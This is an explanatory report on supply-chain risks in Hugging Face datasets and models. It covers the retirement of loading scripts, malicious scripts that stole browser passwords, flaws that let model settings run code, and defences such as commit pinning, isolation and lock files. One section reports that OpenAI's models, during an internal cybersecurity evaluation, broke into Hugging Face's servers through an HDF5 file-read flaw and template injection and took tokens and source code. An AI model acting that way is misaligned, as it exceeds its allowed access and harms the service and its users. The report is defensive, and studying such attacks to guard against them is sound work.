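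The change surprised owners, one of whom wrote in the same thread that the viewer had still worked the day before. Another owner objected, in the discussion *Dataset Viewer issue*, that their script followed Hugging Face's tutorial and contained no "arbitrary" code. The script was probably harmless, but the servers would have run whatever the file contained, and the owner could have replaced it at any time. To exempt harmless scripts, Hugging Face would have had to read each one, and again after every edit.

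Hugging Face made a few exceptions. In *Dataset Viewer issue*, a separate discussion with the same title, exx8 reported that a dataset from the Polo Club of Data Science had lost its viewer. Hugging Face's staff called the dataset an important asset for the community and added it to a list of allowed scripts. It is unclear whether this approval covered only the script's version at the time or later versions too.

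### The search for malicious scripts

Security researchers warned about loading scripts before anyone systematically searched for malicious ones. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 report on Tencent's security blog about risks in Hugging Face's open-source components. The other reports they cite on malicious code in the Hub's repositories mostly concern models.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for actual attacks by running their detection system, MalHug, for over three months on a copy of the Hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The copy included 176,386 datasets, of which 6,578 (3.73%) had loading scripts.

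MalHug first searched each script for functions that attackers often use. A match alone is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary loading scripts also have to open files and download things. Python's `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, appeared 456 times in the scripts, and the researchers found no malicious use of it. They also counted 74 uses of `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code, and 25 calls that run operating-system commands.

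The next step, taint analysis, looked for a path that data could take through the program from a "source", such as the settings where people often keep passwords, to a "sink", such as a function that sends data over the internet. A script that only reads those settings, or only downloads a file, has no such path. MalHug also compared the code with known patterns, because an attacker can put a series of system commands into a single piece of text, which an analysis of Python functions can't follow. Finally, experienced researchers examined the results by hand.

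They identified nine malicious scripts, which is about one in 730 scripts or one in 20,000 datasets. The paper describes two of them.

The script in `Besthpz/best` closed any running copy of Google Chrome, decrypted the browser's saved passwords and login cookies, and sent them to a remote server. A login cookie can let a thief into an account without the password. The script then packed the stolen data into a password-protected ZIP file.

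The `__init__` method of the script in `Yash2998db/stan_small` ran system commands to find out the operating system, the running programs and the user's name, then sent the results to an outside web address. An attacker could use this information to decide which machines to investigate further. A security researcher might write a similar script to prove that code had run on somebody else's computer, but Zhao and colleagues count this one as malicious.

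Some of the nine scripts and 91 malicious models that MalHug found were demonstrations by researchers that did no direct harm, so there may have been fewer than nine real attacks through datasets. There could also have been more, because MalHug couldn't open 463 datasets with restricted access and might miss an attack that used functions outside its list. It is unknown how many people loaded the nine scripts, or whether any of the scripts started out harmless and changed after gaining users.

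Malicious scripts were rare, but existing defences were poor at finding them. The Hub already scanned dataset repositories for malware but still hosted these nine. Of the six detection tools that Zhao and colleagues compared, only MalHug examined loading scripts.

### How Hugging Face phased scripts out

For some time Hugging Face had no plans to abandon loading scripts. It wrote in the documentation for version 2.6.0 that people could now publish a dataset without a script, but that this "doesn't mean we are moving away from loading scripts", because scripts gave owners the most control. Hugging Face then restricted them in stages.

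| Version of `datasets` | Date | What happened to a dataset with a script |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2.15.0 | before December 2023 | the script ran without asking |
| 2.16.0 | December 2023 | the library used a Parquet copy if it could, and otherwise ran the script with a warning |
| 2.20.0 | mid-2024 | the script ran only if the user set `trust_remote_code=True` |
| 4.0.0 | July 2025 | the script no longer ran |

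Hugging Face's *huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*, the release notes for the first stage, lists the changes under "Security features". Users now saw a warning that the dataset contained custom code, with a link to where they could read it. They could turn the warning off with `trust_remote_code=True`, or block all such code with a setting on their own machine. At this stage, the script still ran if a user ignored the warning, so the warning didn't prevent an attack.

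Parquet copies protected users better. Hugging Face had already converted many scripted datasets to Parquet, and according to the notes, most of the old ones would now load from these copies. Users got the rows without running the program that had produced them. But somebody has to run the script to make such a copy, and Hugging Face no longer wanted its servers to do this for just any dataset.

The release notes for 2.16.0 said that from "the next major release", users would have to give permission for a dataset's code to run. That release would have been 3.0.0, but Hugging Face made the change earlier, in 2.20.0. The notes for 2.20.0 list it in a single line, "Remove default `trust_remote_code=True`", among dozens of small fixes. The documentation gave security as the reason.

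Meanwhile, Hugging Face helped owners convert their datasets. It added a command to the library that converts a scripted dataset to Parquet, and staff converted some datasets themselves. *Replace script with data files* (mariosasko) is one such conversion. On 15 August 2024, *remove more script docs* (lhoestq, 2024) removed part of the documentation on writing scripts, almost a year before the library stopped running them.

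Version 4.0.0, released on 9 July 2025, removed support for loading scripts and `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face gave no reason in the release notes for going further than the opt-in of version 2.20.0. Security was presumably part of it, but that month a Hugging Face developer told a user that scripts were often a source of errors. Scripts can fail in more ways than Parquet files because they depend on other people's websites and on the versions of Python and other software, any of which can change after the owner has stopped maintaining the script.

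Requiring the user's permission to run a script was also a weak safeguard by itself. A user who gets an error when loading a dataset will probably add whatever setting removes it, and may copy that setting into the next program without reading the script it allows to run. Removing scripts meant that users no longer had to decide whether to trust one, which few of them could judge well.

### What stopped working

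Version 4.0.0 checks whether the repository has a Python file with the repository's name. If it does, the library stops with an error, whatever the file contains. Users of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations, saw this message:

`Dataset scripts are no longer supported, but found conll2003.py`

The person who started the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003* was loading CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for beginners, the way they had learned to. Another user couldn't complete one of Hugging Face's own tutorials because it relied on a dataset with a script named `superb.py`. Older versions of the Common Voice speech recordings also failed to load.

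GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, also stopped loading. NelsonGc reported this in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, and a maintainer replied that they hadn't had time to convert the dataset and would welcome help. Another user then contributed a Parquet version. GAIA's questions come with PDFs, images, spreadsheets and other attachments, and the library can't automatically open such a mixture from one column, so the new version gives the path to each file and users open the files themselves.

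GAIA had an active maintainer and a volunteer, but other datasets depend on owners who may have stopped maintaining them years ago. In *adherence to hf datasets guidelines*, posted on the page of a biomedical dataset, powerkrieger asked whether the owner might update it for the newest library, and nobody had answered. Owners can't solve the problem by uploading a Parquet file if the licence forbids republishing the data, as may be the case for datasets that require a form.

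Version 4.0.0 also changed how the library decodes audio and describes lists, and some complaints about what broke that July concern these changes rather than scripts. There is no count of how many datasets still had scripts by then. The best available guide is the 6,578 that Zhao and colleagues found a year earlier, though owners had converted some of them in the meantime.

In the forum threads *Cannot load Conll2003* and *raw_datasets = load_dataset(“conll2003”)*, people suggested getting around the error by either loading a copy from another account, `lhoestq/conll2003`, or going back to version 3.6.0 or earlier of the library. In *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a user wanted to keep using their own script. The first suggestion was again to use an older version of the library, possibly with an older `huggingface_hub` as well. The user then found that a program can still import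 a builder class like `Archive` from a file on the user's own disk and call it directly. Hugging Face stopped the library from fetching and running other people's scripts, but people can still write the same kind of code for themselves.

### Do the workarounds make users less safe?

Going back to an older version of the library restores the original danger. A user who installs 3.6.0 to load CoNLL-2003 can again run scripts from any repository, and misses later fixes to the library. If a project requires a version below 4.0.0, everyone who installs the project gets the old library, including people who never load a scripted dataset.

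The risk depends on the version. In 3.6.0, scripts still need permission to run, so someone who grants it only for CoNLL-2003, at a commit they have checked, takes a fairly small risk. But the advice to use "3.6.0 or earlier" also allows versions before 2.20.0, which run every script by default. Downgrading isn't always easy. One user who tried to go back to 3.6.0 after the July release kept getting errors.

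Loading a copy from another account avoids the code but makes altered data more likely. Anyone can upload a dataset called `conll2003` to their own account, and a user who replaces a broken name with one from a forum post has no particular reason to trust the new owner. Comparing hashes is little help, because the original repository may have contained only a script, with the data on another website. The user would have to run the old script and compare its output with the rows in the copy.

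In this case the copy looks trustworthy, because its account name, `lhoestq`, is also that of the Hugging Face developer who removed scripts from the library. But this information isn't in the forum posts, and the next suggested copy might belong to a stranger. Where the Hub has its own Parquet copy, users can load that without trusting another account, although its usual address is a mutable reference.

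Removing dataset scripts was not a mistake, even though the workarounds are a real burden. Before December 2023, everyone who loaded a scripted dataset ran its code, mostly without knowing it. Now the code runs only if someone deliberately installs an old version of the library, and everyone else gets an error. Fewer people should need workarounds as owners and volunteers convert the remaining datasets, whereas keeping scripts would have exposed new users indefinitely.

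A user who still needs an old script can limit the risk by running it once, at a pinned commit on an isolated machine, and saving the result as Parquet. They can then load the saved file with a current library.

Pinning also becomes more useful when an owner replaces a script with Parquet files that contain the data, because the commit hash then covers the rows themselves.

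## Can a dataset still run code now that loading scripts are gone?

In July 2026, a year after Hugging Face's library stopped running loading scripts, a malicious dataset ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The attacker didn't need a loading script because the servers' software had two weaknesses that an outsider could exploit with a data file and a settings file. Similar weaknesses have turned up in the software on users' machines, and many models still come with Python code that runs when someone loads them.

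### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face's servers automatically open uploaded datasets to show their rows on the website and make Parquet copies. A dataset's settings tell the software which files to read and how. Both weaknesses were in one loader that follows these settings, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical account published on 27 July. The security writer Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

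One weakness involved HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, and let the attacker read files on the server. An HDF5 file usually contains its own data, but it can instead refer to data in another file, which the program opening it then reads. *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, by the HDF Group, which maintains the format, says this feature has existed since version 1.0.0.

The same organisation explains in *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* how the feature exposed Hugging Face's files:

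1. The attacker uploaded an HDF5 file that gave the location of its data as a file on the server's own disk.
2. The server opened the HDF5 file to process the dataset.
3. The HDF5 library read the file on the disk, with all the permissions of the server's program.
4. The server returned the contents to the attacker as if they were part of the dataset.

Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its permissions on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. The attacker obtained passwords, access tokens and the source code of the program that processed the datasets this way.

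According to the security company Elastic, the attacker first tried to make the loader fetch data from an internal web address, but Hugging Face had already restricted the loader to an approved list of addresses. That list evidently didn't stop the loader from reading files on the server itself.

The other weakness let the attacker run code through a template, which is text with gaps for a program to fill. For example, a program that uses the Python library Jinja2 could turn `reviews-{{ month }}.csv` into `reviews-march.csv`. The part in braces can also be a calculation, so `{{ 6 * 7 }}` becomes 42. If the program doesn't restrict these expressions, whoever writes the template may be able to call Python's own functions and use them to run commands on the computer.

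An outsider can safely choose the month, because the program only inserts the word, but letting an outsider write the template is dangerous. CERT Coordination Center's *Server-Side Template Injection (SSTI) vulnerability exist in Genshi* (2026) describes the same problem in Genshi, another template library, which passes expressions to Python functions that run text as code. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements Used in a Template Engine* lists 462 vulnerabilities of this type.

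The attacker had used the HDF5 file to read source code that showed how the loader handled its settings, which probably made the template weakness easier to find.

Removing loading scripts from the `datasets` library couldn't have prevented any of this. The library now rejects repositories with a loading script, but the attack needed only an HDF5 file and a template. The change also applied to the library on users' computers, while the weaknesses were in the software on Hugging Face's servers. Those servers process uploads automatically, so the attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to load the dataset.

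Heber (2026), the HDF Group's executive director, stresses that HDF5 didn't run the attacker's code and that the feature worked as documented, but accepts that "working as designed" doesn't settle the matter. Heber's account of whose mistake it was seems fair. But because Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing its own software, not the HDF5 library, other services that open strangers' HDF5 files may have the same weakness.

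### Two accounts of what happened

Hugging Face gave a slightly different explanation in its first disclosure, on 16 July. It wrote that the dataset had abused two ways of running code, "a remote-code dataset loader and a template-injection in a dataset configuration". Readers could take the first phrase to mean that the servers were still running loading scripts.

The template appears again in the 27 July timeline, but the "remote-code dataset loader" of the first disclosure is replaced by the HDF5 file, which exposed files but ran no code. It is unclear why Hugging Face chose the earlier wording. The later account is probably more reliable, because it is much more specific and the company was still investigating when it published the first. Elastic also treats the later account as a clarification of the first.

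The two accounts also differ on what the intruder read. The first mentions "a limited set of internal datasets" and leaves open whether the intrusion affected customers. By 27 July, Hugging Face had concluded that the only customer content involved was five datasets, whose names and files suggested they contained exercises and solutions from cybersecurity tests. The intruder also read some technical records of search queries. OpenAI has said its own models carried out the intrusion during an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

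Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models or datasets, and it reported that its published software packages were clean. The intruder did write to some datasets of its own to collect the output of the commands it ran on the servers.

### What write access would have meant

A thief with one owner's token can alter only the repositories that the token covers. An intruder inside the hub could perhaps have altered many popular datasets at once, and everyone who loaded them from `main` would have received the altered rows.

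The timeline covers about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, had about 901,000 recent downloads in June. If that figure covers a month, it works out to around 135,000 downloads in four and a half days. Even if write access came late or lasted only a few hours, a single altered file could have reached thousands of users before anyone at Hugging Face noticed, though not every download leads to a trained model.

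Pinning would have protected users from any commits the intruder added, but if the intruder controlled file delivery, users would also have had to check the hashes themselves.

Code in model repositories would have been a more immediate danger. Anyone who followed `main` and had allowed a model's code to run would have run the intruder's code the next time they loaded the model.

The finding that nobody altered public files also doesn't prove that the intruder couldn't have done so. Dubach makes the same point about software packages in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, noting that the intruder could have had write access even though no unauthorised package came out. Users who recorded commit hashes and file checksums before 9 July can check their own datasets for changes, but everyone else has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

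### Private files in a user's dataset

In the same month, a weakness similar to the HDF5 one became known in the `datasets` library itself. It concerned datasets made up of a folder of files, such as images, and a table describing them. The table's `file_name` column links each row to its file. For example, a row might contain `posters/0412.jpg` and the label "thriller".

The library added this name to the address of the dataset's folder without checking the result. A file name can include instructions to go up to the parent folder, so a malicious dataset could refer to a private file elsewhere on the user's disk. The library then included that file's contents when the user saved the dataset or uploaded it to the Hub, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), the official record of the flaw.

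The private file stays on the user's machine until the user shares the result. Someone who loads a stranger's images, corrects some labels and publishes the new version could therefore publish one of their own passwords with it. This is neither remote code execution nor data poisoning, because no outsider's code runs and the images and labels may be good, but a stolen access token could lead to either.

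OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.9 out of 10. The flaw affects versions of the library up to 5.0.0, and the developers have fixed it.

### Models that come with code

Removing scripts was easier for datasets than it would be for models. Once somebody has converted a dataset to Parquet, users no longer need the script that built it. But a new type of model may need calculations that no existing library can do, so its developers upload Python code along with the weights, as they did for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face's `transformers` library, which loads models, therefore still has the `trust_remote_code` setting.

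Siddiq and colleagues counted model repositories with custom code on five hubs. The table shows these counts and how many of the repositories got at least one warning from Bandit, a program that searches Python code for risky patterns.

| Hub | Model repositories | With custom code | Share | Of these, with a Bandit warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | 7.70% |
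| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | 31.92% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | 6.73% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | 46.15% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | 75.00% |

That makes 46,097 repositories, which the paper rounds to about 45,000. Their number grew quickly while Hugging Face was phasing out dataset scripts. Developers created dozens of them a month on Hugging Face in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025.

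The repositories contained 128,487 Python files. Many of these never run when someone loads the model, so the researchers traced which files the loading process could reach and examined only those 67,009.

Most of the warnings were minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings concerned `assert`, a statement that stops a program when a condition is false. Another 11% concerned passwords written into the code, but many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit looks for variable names such as "token", which in language-model code usually means a piece of text.

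Semgrep, another scanner, focuses on more serious problems and flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories. Many of its warnings were about pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens the file, and 494 were about `eval`. Both are dangerous with untrusted input, but ordinary model code also uses them.

The researchers also searched for known malware with thousands of detection rules. Most matches on Hugging Face were for the signature of a 3D graphics format, and the researchers found no clear evidence of planted malware. Four other security tools found nothing in the code that runs on loading. The study is therefore better evidence of careless programming than of attacks.

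One of Bandit's common warnings on Hugging Face, raised in 3,803 places, was about model code that downloads something from the Hub without fixing the version. Someone could therefore pin a model's commit, check all the code in it, and still run a program that fetches the newest files from a different repository.

### How the hubs differ

The data don't support a firm ranking of hubs by how risky their code is, because the scanners' results differ and the percentages for PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab come from very few repositories. Bandit gave warnings for nearly a third of OpenCSG's repositories with custom code, but Semgrep did so for only 4.5%. On ModelScope, Semgrep flagged 15.9% of repositories and Bandit flagged 6.7%.

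As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning of uploads, which checks for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords. OpenMMLab has no automatic scanning, but its maintainers review every contribution, which is feasible with 16 repositories but would not be with two million. PyTorch Hub asks users to confirm that they trust a repository, while ModelScope warns them only after the download. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanning or warnings for OpenCSG.

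None of the five isolates a model's custom code from the rest of the machine, so the user's permission is often the last safeguard, and it is a weak one if users don't understand what they are allowing. The researchers read about 600 developer discussions and found that some developers thought `trust_remote_code` only let the library read descriptive information, while others confused it with version pinning.

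### Code that ran without permission

For about six months, some `transformers` users were exposed to code in a model's repository even with `trust_remote_code` off, which should have kept them safe. Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, describes how a model's settings file could make the library download and run a program despite the setting.

The settings file describes the model's structure, such as its number of layers. The library copied every field in the file into its own internal settings, including one meant only for the library's use. That field selects the software for part of the model's calculations, and the software can come from the Hub. An attacker could enter a repository's name there, and the library would download and run that repository's code without a warning.

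The attack worked only if the user had also installed `kernels`, an optional package that provides faster software for graphics processors. Pluto reports that the flaw affected versions from 4.56.0, released in August 2025, until 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, from the US government's database of software flaws, lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's range is probably more accurate, because the company identified the change that introduced the flaw.

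Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of affected versions while the flaw was open, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. Since an attack needed both an affected version and `kernels`, the smaller number is a better guide to how many installations were at risk. Pluto argues that installations with both were the most valuable targets, because machines with graphics processors often hold passwords for cloud services. There seems to be no known attack that used the flaw.

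If a model's settings already contained the malicious field, pinning the model would have frozen the second repository's name but not its code, which the attacker could still have changed. A pinned list of image links has the same problem, except that here the new content is a program.

GCVE (2026) records another flaw, in version 5.2.0, that affected LightGlue models. When someone loaded one, part of the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own settings file, so the repository's owner could grant a permission that only the user was supposed to give.

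Similar mistakes occur outside Hugging Face. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined model-loading software advertised as secure and found six previously unknown flaws that let an attacker run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library for building models, even though Keras files describe a model in JSON instead of containing a program. The researchers conclude that a file format can't guarantee safe loading.

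A loading script is still more dangerous than a data format, because it is designed to run whatever code its owner writes. An attack through a data or settings file depends on a bug in the software that reads it, and once the developers fix the bug, the attack no longer works on anyone who upgrades.

### Old versions that stay in use

Many people don't upgrade quickly. Nearly three months after the `transformers` fix, the vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations, or seven to eight million downloads a week. Some of these downloads probably came from automated systems that repeatedly reinstall the same version, so the number of people installing them is smaller.

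Users also had little reason to upgrade quickly at first. The release notes for 5.3.0 mentioned a security vulnerability among routine fixes but didn't give its severity. The official record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported Pluto's announcement on 4 June.

There seems to be no similar count for the `datasets` library. Anyone who downgraded to an old version to load CoNLL-2003 is exposed to the flaw that can reveal private files, as well as the risk from loading scripts.

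A team that keeps an old version of the loading software to repeat a training run also keeps that version's security flaws. Those flaws become a serious risk if the team uses the same installation to try new datasets from strangers.

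## What can trainers and hubs do besides pinning?

People who train models can protect themselves in several ways on their own, which mostly take disk space and some extra work. But they depend on the hub to keep old versions online and to warn everyone who has downloaded a bad one.

### Opening untrusted data on a separate machine

Isolation is useful for any untrusted dataset, not just for running old loading scripts. A team can download the files to a separate computer or virtual machine that holds no passwords, access tokens or private files. It then disconnects that machine from the internet, loads the dataset and saves the rows as Parquet. Only the Parquet file goes to the training machine. Hostile code that runs while the machine is offline has little to steal and no internet connection to send it over.

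The July 2026 intrusion is good evidence for isolation, because the attacker got tokens and source code that the program opening the datasets could read. Relying on permission prompts is riskier. The CERT Coordination Center reports that versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 of `transformers` saved Python files from a model's repository to the user's disk before asking whether the user trusted them. Isolation adds a step for each new dataset and doesn't protect against poisoned rows.

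### Recording the version of every run

The cheapest measure is to save the dataset's commit hash with each trained model, which even a user who follows `main` can do. Hugging Face's download command supplies the hash:

```
hf download acme/reviews --repo-type dataset
```

According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the download command fetches the latest commit on `main` unless the user requests another revision. It then prints the path of the folder that holds the files, and this path contains the full commit hash.

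The training program should then load that hash. If it requests `main` again, it may get a newer commit than the one in the record. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, had a security flaw of this kind. Checkmarx's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* explains that the library resolved `main` once to check whether a model could be trusted and again to download it. If the owner saved a new commit in between, the library loaded a version it hadn't checked. Version 0.38.0 fixed this. *Facehugger vulnerabilities in Hugging Face Diffusers open door to supply chain attacks*, by Zafran, the security company that found the flaw, traces every variant of its attack to the two separate requests.

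According to a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, Hugging Face's function for downloading a whole repository resolves a name such as `main` to a commit hash once, while the function for single files generally keeps using the name. A program that downloads `train.csv` and `test.csv` separately from `main` could therefore get files from two different commits.

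Recording the hash of the dataset used to train each model lets a team identify which models to retrain if someone later discovers a bad version, although it doesn't prevent any attack.

### Keeping a private copy

A private copy protects a team if the owner deletes the dataset or squashes its history. The team should also make its own list of checksums and store it separately, such as with the project's code, so that anyone who alters the copy would have to alter the list too to go unnoticed.

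DVC, a program for tracking versions of data, can make such a list. In an example project on DagsHub, the entry for the training data gives the folder's size (136,492,070 bytes), the number of files (6,003) and one checksum for the whole folder. The checksum uses MD5, which is fine for detecting accidental damage. SHA-256 is a better choice against attackers, because they can easily create MD5 collisions.

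Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command can also check a copy. It compares cached files with their checksums on the Hub and reports missing files. The developer hanouticelina (2025) proposed the command in October 2025. It detects damage on the user's disk, but the Hub supplies the expected checksums, so if an intruder controlled the Hub, only the team's own list of checksums would be reliable.

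Some companies download through a private mirror, which keeps local copies of what their staff request. A mirror doesn't pin the version by itself. JFrog, which sells one, also defaults to the `main` revision in its download command for Hugging Face datasets.

Storing a private copy of a dataset costs almost nothing if it is a few gigabytes, but is expensive if it is many terabytes. The licence may also restrict copying. And when the owner removes somebody's photograph on request, the photograph stays in every private copy until each copy's holder deletes it.

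### Moving to a new version

Before switching to a newer commit, a team can list the rows that changed. Suppose that a team trained a model on `acme/reviews` at `5e92bd3`, and that `main` now points to a new commit, `d83b60e`. The team first compares the checksums of `train.csv` in the two commits. If they matched, only the dataset card would need checking. Here they differ, so the team loads both versions and prints every row that appears in only one of them:

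```python
from datasets import load_dataset

def rows(commit):
    data = load_dataset("acme/reviews", revision=commit, split="train")
    return data.to_pandas()

both = rows(OLD).merge(rows(NEW), how="outer", indicator=True)
print(both[both["_merge"] != "both"])
```

`OLD` and `NEW` stand for the full hashes. The program prints 14 lines because each of the seven edited reviews appears once in its old form and once in its new form.

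| Reviews | Old version | New version | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (row 412) | "negative" | "positive" | the review praises the film, so the new label is right |
| 1 | a misspelt word | the correct spelling | harmless |
| 5 | "negative" | "positive" | all five condemn the film, and all five films are from the same studio |

The last five edits could come from an attack or a faulty script, but the new labels are wrong either way. The team stays on `5e92bd3`, reports the five rows on the dataset's discussion page and makes the two good corrections in its private copy. It also saves both hashes, the list of changed rows and the reason for its decision, so that nobody has to repeat the work.

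Training should now use the private copy, because both versions are in the cache after the comparison and the `datasets` library may load the wrong one if the machine is offline. The comparison also doesn't detect a change in the order of the rows, or the removal of a duplicate row while another copy remains.

When a large dataset changes, people can compare the two versions to find which rows to read. In the invented swap described earlier, 250 of 100,000 answers were bad, and reading 100 random rows gave a 22% chance of seeing one. Suppose the owner had also corrected 4,750 other answers, so that 5,000 rows changed in all. Reading 100 random changed rows would give a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. The reader would still have to recognise it, and nobody seems to have tested how well people do that.

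Comparing versions of a dataset can't show that the first one was sound. Screening the data for poisoned rows is an imperfect substitute, because they can look just like ordinary ones.

### A scanner for unpinned names

Trainers are more likely to keep up these habits if their tools help. Alongside their audit of public code, Hinds and Kammel developed rule B615 for the code scanner Bandit. Bandit has included the rule since version 1.8.6, and its release notes credit the change to Hinds (Bandit, 2025).

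Bandit's *B615* rule flags calls that give no revision or that name a branch or tag, the same calls that the audit counted as unsafe. Its examples also include a call that names a pull request, `snapshot_download(repo_id="org/model_name", revision="refs/pr/1")`.

Each warning gives the file and line number and is rated "medium" severity and "high" confidence. A project can run Bandit on every proposed code change and reject any that add an unpinned name.

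Like other scanners, Bandit has trouble checking a revision that comes from a variable or a settings file. Earlier versions of the rule could flag `revision=REVIEWS_VERSION` even if the value was a proper commit hash. The notes for version 1.9.4 list a fix for this "false positive when revision is set via variable" (Bandit, 2026), but Bandit presumably now accepts some variables whose value is `main`. It also doesn't check download commands outside Python code, such as `hf download` in a shell script.

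The rule takes almost no effort to use and prevents careless omissions. There seems to be no later count of public code showing whether more people have pinned their data since Bandit introduced the rule.

A warning from Hugging Face's own software would reach many more people than one from a security scanner, which few of them run. It should be easy to add. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* includes a pattern for recognising a full commit hash, so the library can already distinguish a hash from a branch or tag. The `hf` program also prints a warning when a newer version of itself is available, but its guide describes no warning for users who download a dataset from `main`.

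In NVIDIA's document-retrieval software, *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* has a central table of Hugging Face models and their revisions. If a model isn't in the table, the program logs a warning and uses `main`, or stops with an error in "strict" mode. The same approach would work for datasets. Strict mode is safer for long training runs, where few people would see a warning in the log.

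### Lock files for datasets

Package managers save the exact version of each software library in a lock file, and later installations use the same versions until somebody asks for an update. One stated purpose of the lock file in Bazel, a build tool, is to prevent unexpected updates. Dagger, another build tool, can record a Git branch or tag together with the commit hash it pointed to, and developers refresh these entries with `dagger update`.

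Hugging Face already has a lock file for kernels, the small programs that speed up calculations on graphics processors. Hugging Face's *kernels lock* describes how it works:

1. The developer lists each kernel's name and a version number, such as 1, in the project's settings.
2. The command `kernels lock` finds the current commit hash for each kernel.
3. It writes the hashes to a file called `kernels.lock`, with a checksum for each variant of the kernel.
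4. The developer saves this file with the project's code, and `kernels download` then fetches the locked versions.

Hugging Face doesn't seem to offer an equivalent for datasets. An entry for the film reviews might look like this:

```json
{
  "repo_id": "acme/reviews",
  "requested": "main",
  "sha": "5e92bd308f61ac794d20b7e3f5186c0a9e47d12b"
}
```

Nobody would have to copy a hash from a web page, and a single command could update it. The update would appear in the project's history, where a colleague could ask to see the changed rows. The entry also keeps the readable name next to the hash, as Rapaport and colleagues recommend for build tools and package managers.

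A dataset lock file that records checksums could stop users from unknowingly loading changed data, much as Go's package system blocked changed code in 2025. The maintainers of `go-containerregistry`, a Google software library, deleted version 0.20.4 and recreated it with extra commits. Because Go's package system had a checksum of the original, users got an error instead of the changed code. The maintainers had to publish version 0.20.5 and document that 0.20.4 was unusable as a Go module.

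A project that updates its lock file every night without reviewing the changes is hardly safer than one that follows `main`, though it does have a record of each version.

### What Hugging Face offers

Hugging Face already has several features that make an attack harder or easier to notice.

| Feature | What it helps against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scans | known malicious files | altered rows and labels |
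| Signed commits | someone posing as the author | bad edits by the author |
| Access controls | stolen passwords and tokens | a dishonest owner |
| Permanent identifiers (DOIs) | citations that stop working | programs that load `main` |
| Webhooks | changes that go unnoticed | users who haven't set one up |

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the Hub scans every file at each commit and shows a warning on the repository's page if it finds an unsafe file. A scan can take a few minutes, so someone might download a new file before the scan finishes. People who load a dataset from Python may also never open the page.

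Authors can sign commits with a private key to prove that the commits are theirs, and the Hub marks valid signatures with a "Verified" badge. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that signing was added partly to give machine-learning benchmarks a source that people could verify cryptographically. A thief who has only an access token can't sign with the owner's key, but this helps only if someone checks the signatures.

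Some newer access controls reduce the need for tokens and passwords. Since June 2026, owners have been able to publish from automated systems on GitHub or GitLab without storing a Hugging Face token there, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). By November, the *Changelog* also listed passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint or security key instead of a password. The many leaked tokens in public datasets suggest that owners need these measures. Organisations can also limit what a thief can do with one member's account by giving members only the access they need. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* lists four roles for this, from "read" to "admin".

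The Hub can also give a repository a DOI, a permanent identifier like the ones journal articles have. A DOI helps readers find the dataset, but `load_dataset` takes a revision, not a DOI, so a paper still needs to give the commit hash.

By September 2026, Hugging Face let users watch a single repository instead of a whole account, but it still listed no notification for ordinary commits.

Webhooks remain the way to learn of these changes. They can now start a job on Hugging Face's computers, so a user may no longer need a separate server. The job could compare the old and new rows after each commit and send the result to the team. The free limit of 1,000 messages a day per webhook should be ample for most people. One use Hugging Face suggests is fine-tuning a new model whenever a dataset changes. Without a check first, this would train a model on swapped data before anyone had seen the data.

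Rapaport and colleagues want code-hosting sites to publish a log of when tags appear, move or disappear. A webhook can give one user such a log, but only from the day they set it up. A public log on each dataset's page would let newcomers see past changes too, and would be most useful if the owner couldn't erase it.

### Freezing published versions

As of November 2026, Hugging Face doesn't appear to let owners freeze a version of a dataset. GitHub has offered this for software since 2025. When a developer publishes an immutable release, nobody can move its tag to another commit or change the attached files. GitHub's *Immutable releases* explains that the developer can still delete the release and then the tag, but can never reuse the tag name, even if someone deletes the repository and creates a new one with the same name.

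These rules would suit datasets because owners could still remove material on request, which permanent storage would prevent. Under GitHub's rules, an owner could delete version 1.0 and publish a corrected version 1.1, but neither the owner nor a thief with the owner's token could put different data under the name "v1.0". Anyone who requested the old tag would get an error instead of altered rows.

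GitHub also creates a signed record of the tag, the commit hash and the files, which users can check outside GitHub. GitHub has shown a SHA-256 checksum for each newly uploaded release file since June 2025, according to its *Releases now expose digests for release assets* (2025).

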